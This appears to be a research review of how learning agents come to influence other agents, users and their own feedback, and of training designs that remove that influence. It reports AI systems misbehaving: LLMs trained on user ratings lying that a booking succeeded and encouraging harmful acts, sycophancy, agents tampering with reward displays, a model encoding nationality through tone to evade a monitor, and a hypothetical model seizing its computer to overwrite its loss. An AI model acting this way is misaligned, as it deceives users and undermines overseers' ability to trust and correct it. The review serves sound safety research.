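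Lee and colleagues trained this rule with a sampled-score method. They added random noise to the rule's outputs and reinforced the changes that led to higher returns later in a lifetime of 100 matches. They could in principle have backpropagated through the whole lifetime instead, but that gradient would pass through both agents' updates, and such gradients tend to explode. Training used the exact values of both agents' policies, but the finished rule needs no access to the opponent's policy, parameters or payoffs.

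Against a naive learner in the prisoner's dilemma, DUOS ended up cooperating in 16.4 percent of rounds while the naive learner cooperated in 92.9 percent. Lee and colleagues tested whether DUOS's final strategy alone explained this by replaying the games with that strategy fixed from the first match. The naive learner then cooperated in only 14.1 percent of rounds, so the exploitation depended on how DUOS kept changing its policy. When DUOS played a copy of itself, both cooperated in 99.8 percent of the final rounds.

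The result did not carry over to the Coin Game, where the rule can only rescale an ordinary REINFORCE update. The rule learned to leave that update almost unchanged, so DUOS behaved like an ordinary REINFORCE learner.

### Rewarding actions that help a cooperative partner

Another line of work keeps an explicit shaping term but calculates it with much less compute. *LOQA* (2024) models the other agent as more likely to choose actions with higher estimated values. Those values depend on what agent 1 does, so agent 1 can shape the other agent's choices through them without simulating a parameter update.

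Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), in *Advantage Alignment Algorithms*, reduced this to a product of two numbers. An action's *advantage* is how much better it is than the policy's average in that situation. Their method replaces agent 1's advantage at time t with

A₁(t) + βγ · [sum over k < t of γ^(t−k) A₁(k)] · A₂(t),

where γ is the discount factor and β sets the strength of shaping. The sum in brackets is positive if the game has recently gone better than expected for agent 1. In that case, training favours actions that help agent 2. If the game has gone badly, it favours actions that hurt agent 2.

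Suppose cooperating has an advantage of −0.3 for agent 1 and +1 for agent 2, and βγ is 1. If the bracketed sum is +0.5, the modified advantage is +0.2 and training reinforces cooperation. If the sum is −0.5, the modified advantage is −0.8 and training discourages it. This is close to tit-for-tat, which the agents learned in the prisoner's dilemma. In the Coin Game, they cooperated with each other and with an agent that always cooperated, but an agent that always defected could not exploit them.

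Duque and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions on the policy's parameters, LOLA's shaping term consists of products of the two agents' advantages, as theirs does. LOQA's shaping term has nearly the same form as theirs. Duque and colleagues also proved that their term is zero at a Nash equilibrium, where neither agent can gain by changing its policy alone, so it does not push agents away from the equilibrium as LOLA's can.

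The formula extends to many agents by adding up the products. *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (Duque, Ciuca et al., 2026) applied it to a simulated economy with five companies and three investors over 100 years. Companies could spend money to reduce climate risk for everyone. Advantage alignment produced higher total wealth than PPO, even when the PPO investors also received a reward for supporting companies that invested in mitigation. But in the original simulation, selfish agents did about as well as cooperative ones, and it became a clear social dilemma only after the researchers made mitigation spending 70 times as effective.

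### Shaping what others believe

An agent can also influence others by changing what they believe about it. Sane, Sivachandran and Paleja (2026), in *Differentiable Belief-based Opponent Shaping*, placed this and LOLA under one theorem. Suppose the other agent has an internal state s that it updates by a differentiable rule, sₜ₊₁ = U(sₜ, θ₁, ξₜ), where ξₜ is what it observes. For any differentiable objective J of agent 1, the gradient is

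dJ/dθ₁ = ∂J/∂θ₁ + (∂J/∂s) · (ds/dθ₁).

The chain rule gives the gradient a direct term and a shaping term. If s is the other agent's parameters and U is a gradient step, the shaping term contains LOLA's mixed second derivative. If s is a belief and U is Bayes' rule, the program needs only first derivatives, and s may be just a few probabilities.

D-BOS is a method for games in which players have hidden roles. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 50 percent chance that a player is a spy. The player then makes a move that spies make 80 percent of the time and allies 40 percent, so the observer's estimate rises to 67 percent. If spies made that move 70 percent of the time, the estimate would rise only to 64 percent. D-BOS differentiates through several such updates, and a critic estimates how much the resulting beliefs are worth to the player.

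An earlier method, *Bayesian belief manipulation*, rewards deception directly. D-BOS has no such reward, so depending on the game, training can favour hiding a role from adversaries or revealing it to allies. D-BOS outperformed both PPO and the earlier method in hidden-role games, with the largest gains in games that mixed allies and adversaries.

The calculation assumes that observers know how often each role makes each move, and that they update this knowledge as soon as the policy changes. This is reasonable in these games because all agents share one policy network, but a person watching a newly retrained agent would still interpret its moves based on how it behaved before.

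### Language-model agents

*Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi, 2025) tested whether language models can shape each other's learning. Both players were copies of gemma-2-2b-it, a small open model, trained with PPO. Each move was a single token such as "C" or "D". The ordinary learner updated its parameters after every 20-round episode, while the shaper updated only after five episodes, to increase its total payoff across all five. The shaper's prompt contained the last move and a count of all earlier outcomes, so the shaper could respond to changes in the other model's behaviour.

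| Game | Payoff structure | Effect of the shaper |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | Defecting always pays more in a single round, but mutual cooperation beats mutual defection | Exploited the learner |
| Matching pennies | One player wins if the choices match, the other if they differ | Exploited the learner |
| Chicken | Going straight beats a player who swerves, but both lose heavily if neither swerves | Exploited the learner |
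| Stag Hunt | Hunting stag pays most, but only if both players do it | Led both to coordinate |
| Cooperative prisoner's dilemma | A version with payoffs changed to favour cooperation | Improved the joint outcome |

Without a shaper, two ordinary learners in the prisoner's dilemma ended in mutual defection, with an average payoff of 1 per round. The results show that a language model can learn to shape another through its moves, without access to the other's parameters. But these agents played simple matrix games without written reasoning or conversation, and the learner kept updating its parameters on the shaper's moves. A deployed model with frozen parameters could still react to a shaper within a conversation, but the effect would not carry into the next one without some form of memory.

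### What decides between cooperation and exploitation

Every method here trains an agent mainly to increase its own return, so whether shaping can also benefit the other player depends on the game's payoffs. In Stag Hunt, the shaper's best outcome is also best for the other player. In matching pennies, one player can gain only at the other's expense. The prisoner's dilemma allows both results. In the worked example, agent 1 can induce cooperation with tit-for-tat and get −1, or with extortion and get −0.6.

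Whether an agent learns to extort or cooperate depends largely on its partners in training. Extortion works against a naive learner, which follows its gradient toward cooperation even if cooperating gains it very little. Another shaper can refuse to cooperate on those terms. When Lu and colleagues trained M-FOS first against naive learners and then increasingly against another M-FOS agent, the pair's average reward was −1.01, close to that of full cooperation.

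Lee and colleagues' tournament allows a more direct comparison. They scored how each method played against a copy of itself in the prisoner's dilemma, on a scale where the worst entrant got 0 and the best got 1. M-FOS agents trained only against naive learners scored 0.005. M-FOS agents trained with each other scored 1.028, which could exceed 1 because they played outside the tournament.

DUOS's cooperation with copies of itself is weaker evidence than LOLA's that self-interest leads to cooperation, because each LOLA agent maximized only its own return. DUOS played 40 percent of its initial training lifetimes against itself, and in those games each copy received the average of the two payoffs, so training directly rewarded joint success. Against naive learners, DUOS received only its own payoff.

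Agents that learned to exploit naive learners can do badly against other shapers. In Lee and colleagues' version of Chicken, players get 3 each if both swerve and nothing if both go straight. M-FOS and SHAPER had learned to go straight, and DUOS did not give way, so most of their rounds against it ended in a crash.

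## How influence is learned without a differentiable path

M-FOS learned to extort other agents without differentiating through their updates, but its training was designed to favour influence. A forecaster or a chatbot usually has a narrower task. If no derivative connects its output to the consequences, whether training can still teach it to steer them depends on what besides the gradient determines which outputs and models are kept.

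### Why prediction training gives no credit for steering

In *Partial Agency* (2019), Abram Demski considers a network that answers a series of questions, where a slightly wrong answer to question 1 would make question 2 trivial. The gradient on question 1 weakens whatever produced the wrong answer. The gradient on question 2 strengthens the parts of the network that give the easy answer, whether or not they helped to make it easy. Demski compares the parts that didn't help to parasites, because they benefit from the manipulation without being weakened by the gradient on question 1. Over time they should displace the parts that manipulate.

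Demski later extended the argument to predictors that average many hypotheses, weighted by how well each has predicted. Suppose a manipulative hypothesis starts with 90 percent of the weight and a free-riding one with 10 percent. On odd-numbered questions, the manipulator gives the correct answer a probability of 0.4 and the free-rider gives it 0.5. On even-numbered questions, which the manipulation has made easy, both give it 0.9. Each pair of questions multiplies the free-rider's weight relative to the manipulator's by 1.25, so after ten pairs the free-rider has slightly more than half the total weight. Once the manipulator has too little weight to shape the combined answer, the manipulation stops.

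Manipulation could survive if the same parts of the network happened to produce both the high-loss answer and the easy one, but Demski considers this arrangement fragile. Reinforcement learning differs because it explicitly tracks how actions affect later rewards.

In *Thoughts on safety in predictive learning*, Steven Byrnes (2021) makes a related argument about unintended side effects. A pattern of computation in a model might happen to flip bits in nearby memory, a hardware fault called row-hammer, and so overwrite the answer that the program compares with the model's prediction. Backpropagation can't compute a gradient through the fault because it isn't one of the program's operations, so training is about as likely to drop the pattern as to keep it. Trial and error would keep the pattern and find better versions, because it selects on the score alone.

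*Numerical differentiation* also captures influence. It changes each parameter slightly, reruns the whole calculation and measures how the loss changes. If the concert website publishes forecasts of 0.60 and then 0.61, and compares the average losses over enough concerts, its gradient estimate will include the influence term of about −0.08, which backpropagating on individual outcomes leaves out.

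### Hidden and revealed incentives

Developers often add a second layer of training that tunes settings such as the learning rate, or keeps the best of several models. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) tested whether such a layer can make a learner start to change its own data.

They call an incentive *present* if some behaviour would improve performance. The incentive is *revealed* to a learner that would, given enough capacity and training, come to perform the behaviour more often than chance, and *hidden* from a learner that would not. A learner *pursues* the incentive if it actually performs the behaviour. Ordinary retraining hid the bank's incentive to drive its two groups of applicants apart.

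The second layer in most of their experiments was *population-based training*, which trains many learners in parallel. After a fixed number of steps, called the interval, it replaces the worst 20 percent with copies of the best 20 percent and randomly changes the learners' settings. Because it copies parameters as well as settings, it can select directly for parameters that lead a learner to influence the world.

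In one supervised test, a learner predicts two random targets without any inputs. Both targets average zero, so predicting zero for each is best if the learner ignores its influence on them. But if it predicts more than 0.5 for one target, the other will be exactly zero at the next step. Raising the prediction from 0 to just over 0.5 increases the current squared error by about 0.25 on average. If the other target has a variance of 1, this reduces the average error at the next step by 1. The gradient at each step reflects only the immediate increase, and plain gradient descent almost never exploited the effect. Learners often did exploit it under population-based training with a large population. A learner whose prediction rises above 0.5 by chance soon has a lower total loss, so population-based training copies it.

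The reinforcement-learning test is a prisoner's dilemma that an agent plays against its own past self. Cooperating lowers the agent's reward by ½ in the current round and raises it by 1 in the next. Always cooperating therefore averages 0 per round, compared with −½ for always defecting. Krueger and colleagues set the discount factor to zero, so the agent should maximize only its current reward by defecting, and it fails the test if it mostly cooperates.

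| Training method | Result in the prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|
| REINFORCE on the current reward | Almost always defected |
| The same, with population-based training | Often cooperated when populations were large and intervals short |
| The same, with a second REINFORCE layer that adds up rewards over the interval | Cooperated only when the interval was longer than one step |
| Q-learning on the current reward | Mostly cooperated in 10 of 30 runs, after a special start |

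The basic REINFORCE learner scored each action only on its immediate reward, so the delayed benefit of cooperating did not affect its updates. The second REINFORCE layer failed because it counted rewards over a longer period.

Q-learning, which estimates the average reward of each action, failed for another reason. The agent usually repeats its last action. Defecting earns ½ the first time and −½ on every repeat, which lowers the estimated value of defecting until the agent cooperates again. In the failed runs, the estimates for the two actions stayed equal, at about −0.07, and some agents were still cooperating after 50,000 steps. Q-learning failed only when Krueger and colleagues started the agent in the cooperative state and gave it one invented memory of defecting for −½. Otherwise it always learned to defect. Population-based training revealed the incentive even with an interval of one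 step, so they think it exploits the same link between an agent's current policy and its recent past.

They also simulated a news recommender with ten types of user and ten types of article. Showing a user an article raised that user type's interest in the topic, and users visited more or less often depending on how much they liked the top article. A small network learned by gradient descent to predict clicks. In 20 paired trials, adding population-based training, which selected among 20 learners for accuracy every ten steps, made the predictions accurate sooner. It also changed users' interests faster and further, and the mix of users faster. The audience typically shrank to a single type of user within a few hundred steps.

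The simulation builds in these effects on users, so some drift occurs under any training method. To isolate the incentive, Krueger and colleagues compared learners at equal accuracy. Above 60 percent accuracy, learners from population-based training shifted users more than the others, and at low accuracy they shifted users less. The pattern held only if the mix of users could change faster than their interests. The model of users is very crude, but the experiment shows that a recommender can begin to exploit its effect on people when its loss stays the same and only the training procedure changes.

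### Language models and simulated users

Language models learn from users' reactions mostly by sampling and selection, because text blocks the pathwise gradient. For example, in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model with safety training, on thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings from users played by other language models. Each round of training made the best-rated kinds of answer more likely and the worst-rated less likely. Exploration came only from the randomness of the model's sampling.

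Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. A chatbot acting as a therapist encouraged drug use and violence when users hoped to hear that. A booking assistant told users that their booking had gone through when its booking tool had failed. In another setting, users were unsure whether to do something harmful, and those who did it gave better ratings later in the conversation. The model learned to leave out the risks, which made users more likely to go ahead. Training reinforced this through the later ratings, without using a derivative of the user's decision.

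When only 2 percent of the simulated therapy users rewarded harmful answers, the model learned to recognize them from their background and behaved properly with everyone else. Standard tests for flattery and toxicity showed little or no change. When Williams and colleagues had another model remove harmful conversations from the training data, the booking assistant stopped lying but began to talk users out of booking. The simulated users were unrealistic in places. Conversations of up to ten steps did not produce more harm than short ones, because they made training too unstable.

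In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) found a milder version of this in more commercial tasks. Two open models wrote sales pitches, election messages and social media posts, and a simulated audience of 20 personas chose between two versions of each. El and Zou then fine-tuned the models on the versions the majority preferred. One method also trained the model to predict what the audience thought, but no gradient passed through the audience's choice. Harmful content rose in nine of ten comparisons, even though the models had instructions to stay truthful.

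The changes varied by model and task. With the method that predicts thoughts, Qwen's posts beat the untrained model's 57.5 percent of the time, and the share containing disinformation rose from 1.7 to 4.8 percent. Llama's posts also became more popular, but the share containing disinformation fell from 7.8 to 5.5 percent. In sales, Llama's rate of misrepresentation rose only from 2.3 to 2.6 percent. Real people preferred the trained Llama's product descriptions in 520 of 925 comparisons, so its gain in persuasiveness with simulated customers carried over to humans.

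Behavior learned with a simulator doesn't always carry over beyond it. *LOGIGEN* (2026) trained an agent with a language model as the simulated user. The agent's training reward kept rising while its actual competence at the tasks fell, because it had adapted to the simulator's speech patterns. This is model exploitation, even though no gradient passed through the model. Making the simulated user's replies more random reduced this exploitation.

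Meta has applied the same kind of selection to real users. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 generations of the models behind the company's AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The researchers call engagement "inherently non-differentiable", so they trained reward models, mainly on annotators' preferences and partly on behaviour such as whether a user continues the chat within ten minutes. They used the reward models to choose among sampled answers, and tested new models on random groups of users for a week at a time. Seven of the eight models they deployed raised engagement, the best by 19.4 percent on a measure of engagement depth. This is influence on a large scale, but not necessarily manipulation, because the models also became much better at following instructions, which could itself make people chat more.

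### Only sampled behaviour can spread

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, give a formula for what this kind of training does in the ideal case. If π₀ is the original model's probability of an answer y, r is the reward and β is the strength of optimization, the trained model's probability is proportional to

π₀(y) · e^(βr(y)).

Suppose a model agrees with a user's false claim 20 percent of the time, and agreeing earns a reward 1 higher than correcting the user. With β = 1, the model ends up agreeing 40 percent of the time, and with β = 3, 83 percent. An answer that starts with zero probability stays there however high its reward. Shapira and colleagues tested public reward models on questions where the user suggested a wrong answer, and found that agreeing earned a higher average reward on 30 to 40 percent of them. Picking the highest-scoring of several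 sampled answers increased agreement on those questions and reduced it on the rest.

The limit matters most when harmful answers are rare. Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026), in *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, trained 11 models in three of Williams and colleagues' settings, using GRPO with five answers per prompt. If a model gives a harmful answer once in 100 tries, five answers will include at least one harmful answer about 5 percent of the time. Williams and colleagues trained on the ten best and ten worst of 160 conversations, and 160 conversations would include at least one harmful answer 80 percent of the time. Eshuijs and colleagues therefore describe safety training as a filter on what a model can explore.

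But the filter was unreliable. Larger models exploited suggestible users less in the therapy setting but more in the other two. Eshuijs and colleagues attribute the reversal to details such as whether the prompt gives the model the role of therapist and how explicitly it identifies a user as suggestible. Unlike in the formula, answers also share parameters, so training on one can make another more likely. Williams and colleagues found that harmful behaviour learned in one setting often carried over to others.

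*SimHack* (2026) uses the same picture of training to predict when a model will start to exploit flaws in its reward. It tracks only how likely each prompt is to produce a correct answer, an exploit or something else, and alternates between sampling these behaviours and updating their probabilities. *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (2026) offers some evidence that training can find exploits without foresight. When shown 441 pairs of plans written for the same prompts, one successful and one not, a model could not reliably tell which the simulator would score higher.

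### Drift in a predictor that people act on

Predictions can also become self-fulfilling when nothing in training selects for influence. Byrnes describes a model that learns to predict stock prices while people secretly watch its predictions. When it keeps predicting that a price will rise, they buy, and the price goes up. When it predicts a fall, they do nothing, because they don't like betting on falls. Predicted falls are therefore often wrong while predicted rises seldom are, so the model gradually stops predicting falls.

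Suppose a stock rises on 90 percent of days when people are buying and 50 percent of days when they aren't, and people buy whenever a model's forecast probability of a rise is above 0.5. After each day, the model moves its forecast a tenth of the way toward the outcome (1 for a rise, 0 for a fall). From 0.5, a single rise lifts the forecast to 0.55, people start buying, and the forecast tends toward 0.9. From there, six falls in a row would bring it back below 0.5, but the chance of that on any given six days is one in a million. Forecasts of 0.5 and 0.9 are both accurate, but random variation moves the model from 0.5 to 0.9 and almost never back.

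Every update in this example contains only the direct term. The drift goes in one direction because people act on one kind of forecast and ignore the other. Byrnes suggests giving the model information about the purchases so that it can learn why the price rose.

### Goals that training did not select for

A model might also steer because of a goal of its own. Commenting on Demski's essay, Wei Dai argued that training could produce a model that plans to achieve low loss, for example by keeping a small number in the memory location that stores the loss. Such a model would answer all kinds of questions well, so nothing in training would push it to change. If it became capable enough, it could output text that exploits a software flaw, take over the computer and overwrite the number. A stop-gradient would not prevent this, because the steering would come from the model's planning.

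Evan Hubinger, whose notion of "myopia" prompted the essay, replied that he would be very surprised if this happened. He expects trained models to acquire goals that are simple to specify in terms of their inputs, whereas a goal about a memory location would require a detailed model of the computer. He compares this to evolution, which made animals avoid pain but didn't give them the goal of spreading their DNA. Dai answered that the simpler goals would score slightly worse on varied data, so enough training might still favour the complicated one.

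Hubinger does not conclude that prediction training is safe. In the discussion of Byrnes's essay, he argued that a model with goals in the outside world might emerge because it is simpler, even if training never rewarded those goals. Byrnes thought a model unable to plan in the real world would be simpler still and predict just as well. Hubinger suspected that the ability to plan comes with the abilities prediction needs anyway. Neither offered an experiment to settle which kind of model is simpler.

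### What a differentiable path adds

A differentiable path mainly reduces the number of trials needed. Without one, the website needed roughly 9,000 concerts to estimate its gradient from sampled scores. This reduction matters less to a company like Meta, whose products generate millions of conversations.

A differentiable path also lets training favour effects that have never occurred, but only if the response model includes them and they change smoothly with the output. In Krueger and colleagues' supervised test, the target's variance drops abruptly when the prediction passes 0.5. The derivative of that rule is zero at the honest prediction, so differentiating through it would add nothing to the gradient. Selection among learners still produced the effect because some of them crossed the threshold by chance. A chatbot that learns from users' ratings has no differentiable path through its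 users, so a stop-gradient there would not change what it learns.

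## Training designs that remove the influence path

Training on sampled scores or selecting among models can reward a model for influencing the world even when no gradient passes through that influence, so a stop-gradient can't remove the reward. Removing it requires changing which outcomes count toward the score.

### Outcomes that are already settled

The simplest design trains a model only on fixed labels. In *Thoughts on safety in predictive learning*, Byrnes calls this *postdiction*. GPT-3, for example, learned by guessing the next word in texts that people had probably written years earlier. Byrnes argues that this restriction has little downside, because a model that keeps correcting its errors on such data gradually becomes good at prediction too.

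Postdiction removes the influence path during training but not during use. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) proposes a test for whether a trained model favours predictions that make themselves true. The tester asks the model which experiment people will run next and what the result will be, once after saying that people will try to do whatever it predicts and once after saying that they will ignore its answer. If the model predicts simpler experiments when told that people will follow its predictions, it may be choosing futures that are easy to predict.

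### Forecasts that nobody reads

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, proposed a way to train on future outcomes as well. Their *counterfactual oracle* answers questions, and the program hides a few of its answers at random. An automatic system waits for the outcome and scores the hidden answer. Answers that people read earn nothing. If E is 1 when the program hides the answer and 0 otherwise, and S is a proper scoring rule, the reward is

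E × S(outcome, answer).

The best answer is therefore the expected outcome given that nobody reads the answer. Suppose the concert website hides one forecast in 100, and half of the concerts with hidden forecasts sell out. Training leads to a forecast of 0.5, although concerts with a published forecast of 0.5 sell out 56 percent of the time. Training also uses only one concert in 100.

*Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) represents the design with two copies of the world, the actual one and one where nobody reads the oracle's answer. Only the second copy affects the reward, so the oracle has no incentive to influence the first.

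Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small network to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. Publishing a forecast changed a company's profit to 70 percent of what it would otherwise have been plus 60 percent of the forecast. For a company that would earn 10 without a forecast, the trained network predicts 10, and publishing that forecast raises the profit to 13. A published forecast of 17.5 would have been accurate. The network's error on hidden forecasts fell to zero, but its error on published forecasts did not.

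The design also limits the questions people can ask. To learn whether a medical treatment works, they must test the treatment when the program hides the answer. They also can't ask a second oracle the same question, because the first might then predict the effects of the second one's answer. Byrnes adds that a hidden answer could still influence the world through some unnoticed channel, so he thinks postdiction may be safer.

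A forecast of what would happen if nobody read it can be what people need from a warning. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that people who ask about future risks want predictions they can use to stop the predicted events from happening. Its version of the oracle hides answers from people only in the model it uses for planning, so people can read every real answer.

Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, objects that a counterfactual answer describes the wrong world, because the person who asked is going to read it. He would let the answer influence events but leave the oracle no choice between self-fulfilling answers. His oracle reports a set of probabilities C that satisfies

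C = {f(C′) : C′ is a subset of C},

where f(C′) is the probability of the event if people adopt C′ as the answer. Whichever part of the answer people act on, the resulting probability is then still in the set. Several sets may satisfy the equation, and the oracle must report the smallest.

For questions about a single probability, Heitzig also considers answers restricted to intervals. If higher forecasts make the event more likely, the interval runs from the probability without a forecast to the fixed point that repeated questioning would reach from there. In the website example, the interval is 0.5 to 0.6. When there are several fixed points, as in the bank-run example, the smallest set may leave some out, so Heitzig gives another version that includes them all. His results are mathematical, and he notes that sets are difficult to elicit with proper scoring rules, so training a model to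 give such answers would require more than a new loss.

### Replacing a protected variable with its natural value

Some systems have to act on the world, and their designers want to rule out only certain kinds of influence. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) divides the world into a *delicate* part Z, such as users' preferences, and the rest, S. In its causal diagram, arrows run from the action to S and Z, and from both to the reward. An agent can have an incentive to control Z only if a path of arrows leads from its action through Z to the reward.

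A *path-specific objective* removes that path from the calculation of the reward. It scores an action a by

U(a, Z under the default action),

where U is the total reward. The action affects S as usual, but Z takes its *natural value*, the value it would have had if the agent had taken a default action instead. If the website's default is to publish nothing, the objective holds the chance of a sell-out at 0.5 and training leads to a forecast of 0.5. A stop-gradient holds the chance at whatever the current forecast produces, which leads to 0.6.

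In one example, an agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. A long path earns a reward of 1 and a short path earns 10, but a person is standing on the short path, and the agent can push them into a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person and takes the short path. If the objective holds the person's position on the path fixed, pushing gains nothing and the agent takes the long path. But if the person falls in for some other reason, the agent takes the short path.

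Farquhar, Carey and Everitt tested the method on Krueger and colleagues' news recommender, where population-based training had sped up changes in users' interests. They applied it to users' interests but not to users' loyalty to the site. The networks still learned by gradient descent, but population-based training selected among them using scores computed as though users' interests had their natural values.

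Suppose users click on 50 percent of sports articles and 40 percent of political ones, and a recommender that keeps showing political articles raises their click rate to 70 percent. Ordinary selection would favor this recommender over one that shows sports, because it gets 70 percent against 50. Scored on the users' original interests, however, it gets only 40 percent, which is less than the sports recommender's 50.

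The researchers tried three estimates of natural interests: users' initial interests, interests that changed gradually according to a simple rule, and the interests users would have developed under random recommendations. All three slowed the drift by similar amounts without meaningfully reducing accuracy, and added less than 15 percent to the training time. The third worked slightly better than the others. As intended, loyalty changed about as fast as before.

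Users' interests still drifted, because the simulation makes them drift somewhat under any recommender. Accurate recommendations caused more drift than random ones because they showed each user the same topics more often.

Experiments alone can't determine what Z would have been, except for effects over a single step. For longer effects, the designer needs a simulator or further assumptions. The estimate of Z must not depend on the agent's own actions. If the designer estimated natural interests from users who had already seen the recommender's political articles, the estimate might be 60 percent instead of 40, and selection would favour politics again.

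### Feedback on an action the agent did not take

An agent can also influence the feedback that trains it. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, break the link between an action and the feedback on that action. At each step, the program draws two actions independently from the same policy. The agent carries out one, and a supervisor rates the other. The program updates the policy with

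θ ← θ + α × (observed rating) × ∇log π(rated action).

Suppose an agent can work, which deserves a rating of 1, or tamper with the rating display, which deserves 0 but adds 10 to the number shown. With ordinary feedback, working earns 1 and tampering earns 10. With *decoupled approval*, the action being rated is chosen independently of the action the agent takes. If the agent tampers half the time, the average rating shown is 6 for working and 5 for tampering. Tampering raises both averages by 5, so training favours working.

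Uesato and colleagues tested this in a simulated 3D world where agents collected apples. The distance between two blocks stored the feedback, and the agents could move the blocks. The table shows the main results, averaged over two runs.

| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Average true return |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| The same, with a penalty for detected tampering | 84% | 1.2 |
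| Approval of the action taken | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval | 6% | 13.7 |
| Rewards that the agent cannot alter | 6% | 14.8 |

The two approval methods in the table use policy gradients. Both optimize only the current rating, and this alone removed most of the tampering. Without decoupling, the agent still tampered when it came across a block on its way to the apples. With the penalty, the agent learned to move each block a little at a time, and in 46 percent of episodes it tampered without triggering the detector.

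The guarantee for decoupled approval holds only if tampering changes all ratings equally. It fails if an action specifically raises its own rating, as when an assistant flatters its user into approving of flattery. The method also needs accurate ratings of actions that the supervisor may never see carried out. In the experiment, these ratings came from a network trained on the true rewards.

### Short-sighted optimization with far-sighted approval

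Myopic optimization with non-myopic approval (MONA; Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) cuts the path from an action to later rewards. Ordinary reinforcement learning credits an action with the rewards that follow it, whereas MONA credits it only with its immediate reward and an overseer's judgement of how useful it will be later. The agent can still learn the first steps of a long plan, but only if the overseer sees their value in advance.

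In one experiment, a language model wrote tests for a programming task and then wrote code to pass them. With ordinary training, it learned to write correct but trivial tests, so it scored well even though its code did badly on better tests it had not seen. With MONA, it got a lower measured score but wrote better code.

In another experiment, a model rewrote loan applications to remove the applicant's nationality, then used the rewritten text to decide whether to approve each loan. The researchers had made nationality a perfect predictor of the right decision. With ordinary training, the model learned to describe applicants of some nationalities more negatively, and a monitor that looked for mentions of nationality did not detect this. With MONA, nationality did not affect the decisions.

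This protection depends on where the approval comes from. When the researchers had a frozen copy of the model finish each loan decision and used the result as approval, the first model again learned to convey nationality through its tone. The frozen copy responded to the tone, so the approval rewarded the first model for influencing later decisions, which MONA was meant to prevent.

MONA leaves the model with an incentive to mislead the overseer within a single step, so it can't prevent flattery in a chatbot's individual answers. It also keeps the model from learning good plans that no overseer would recognize. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues give the example of Move 37, which surprised top players when the Go program AlphaGo played it in 2016. They did not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025, whose risks they considered limited.

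In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026) examined the third of the original environments, a grid where an agent should push one box into a hole but can score twice if it first blocks a camera with a box. In the original researchers' released data, agents with ordinary training exploited this in 91.5 percent of episodes and behaved as intended in 7.7 percent. With MONA and perfect approval, the figures were 0 and 99.9 percent.

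Heath then replaced perfect approval with classifiers trained to recognize intended behaviour and cheating. The best agent never cheated, but it behaved as intended in only 11.9 percent of episodes. It had trained for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original work, and Heath ran most settings only once. As Heath acknowledges, an agent that fails at everything has no opportunity to cheat, so the pilot doesn't show whether learned approval would remain safe in a competent agent.

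### Penalizing shifts in preferences

A penalty leaves the influence path in place but discourages some uses of it. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, first trained a network on the ten-step histories of 7,500 simulated users. The network estimated each user's current preferences from the items they had seen and chosen. A fixed formula, which the researchers assumed they knew, turned those preferences into the probability of each choice. Repeating this at each step simulates how users would change under a new recommender.

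They then trained recommenders with PPO, so no gradient passed through the simulated users' choices. The penalized objective adds three values for each item a user chooses:

- its value under the user's current preferences, which measures engagement
- its value under their initial preferences
- its value under the preferences they would have developed with random recommendations

If a recommender shifts someone toward items they would not otherwise have liked, the second and third values fall. The table gives totals for recommenders trained directly on the true simulated users. The short-sighted recommenders optimized only the immediate result.

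| Recommender | Current preferences | Initial preferences | Preferences after random recommendations | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Long-term, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Short-sighted, with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Long-term, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

The penalty reduced the long-term recommender's engagement by 30 percent but kept users much closer to both baselines. When training used the learned model of users instead, the penalized recommender scored 15.52 in total with the true users, compared with 3.36 without the penalty. Because the researchers designed the simulation so that long-term training would manipulate preferences, the results don't show how strong this effect is on real platforms.

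The learned model was least reliable where users had shifted most. The model estimated the value of the unpenalized recommender trained on it at 1.48 under the third set of preferences, but the true value was −1.83. It still ranked the penalized recommender higher, but a stronger optimizer could find shifts that the model misses.

A penalty can also give a system an incentive to hold people's preferences near the baseline. Carroll and colleagues say they don't want a system that actively keeps preferences static, and they use two baselines partly to hedge against this. Removing the incentive to change preferences does not create an incentive to preserve them. Krueger and colleagues often prefer removal for this reason, since good arguments or evidence can also change people's minds.

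### Swapping environments

Krueger and colleagues' remedy, *context swapping*, separates a learner from the later effects of its actions. It trains several learners, each in its own copy of the environment, and moves every learner to a different copy at each step. In their prisoner's dilemma, the delayed benefit of cooperating then goes to whichever learner arrives next, so selection no longer favours cooperation.

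In both of their simple tests, swapping brought the unwanted behaviour close to its level without population-based training. The main exception was a population of ten with selection after every step, where learners still cooperated up to 20 percent of the time. Swapping did not work well in the news recommender. When Farquhar, Carey and Everitt repeated that experiment, swapping slowed learning and reduced drift at first. Later it made the recommenders more accurate, and users' interests ended up drifting further than they did without swapping.

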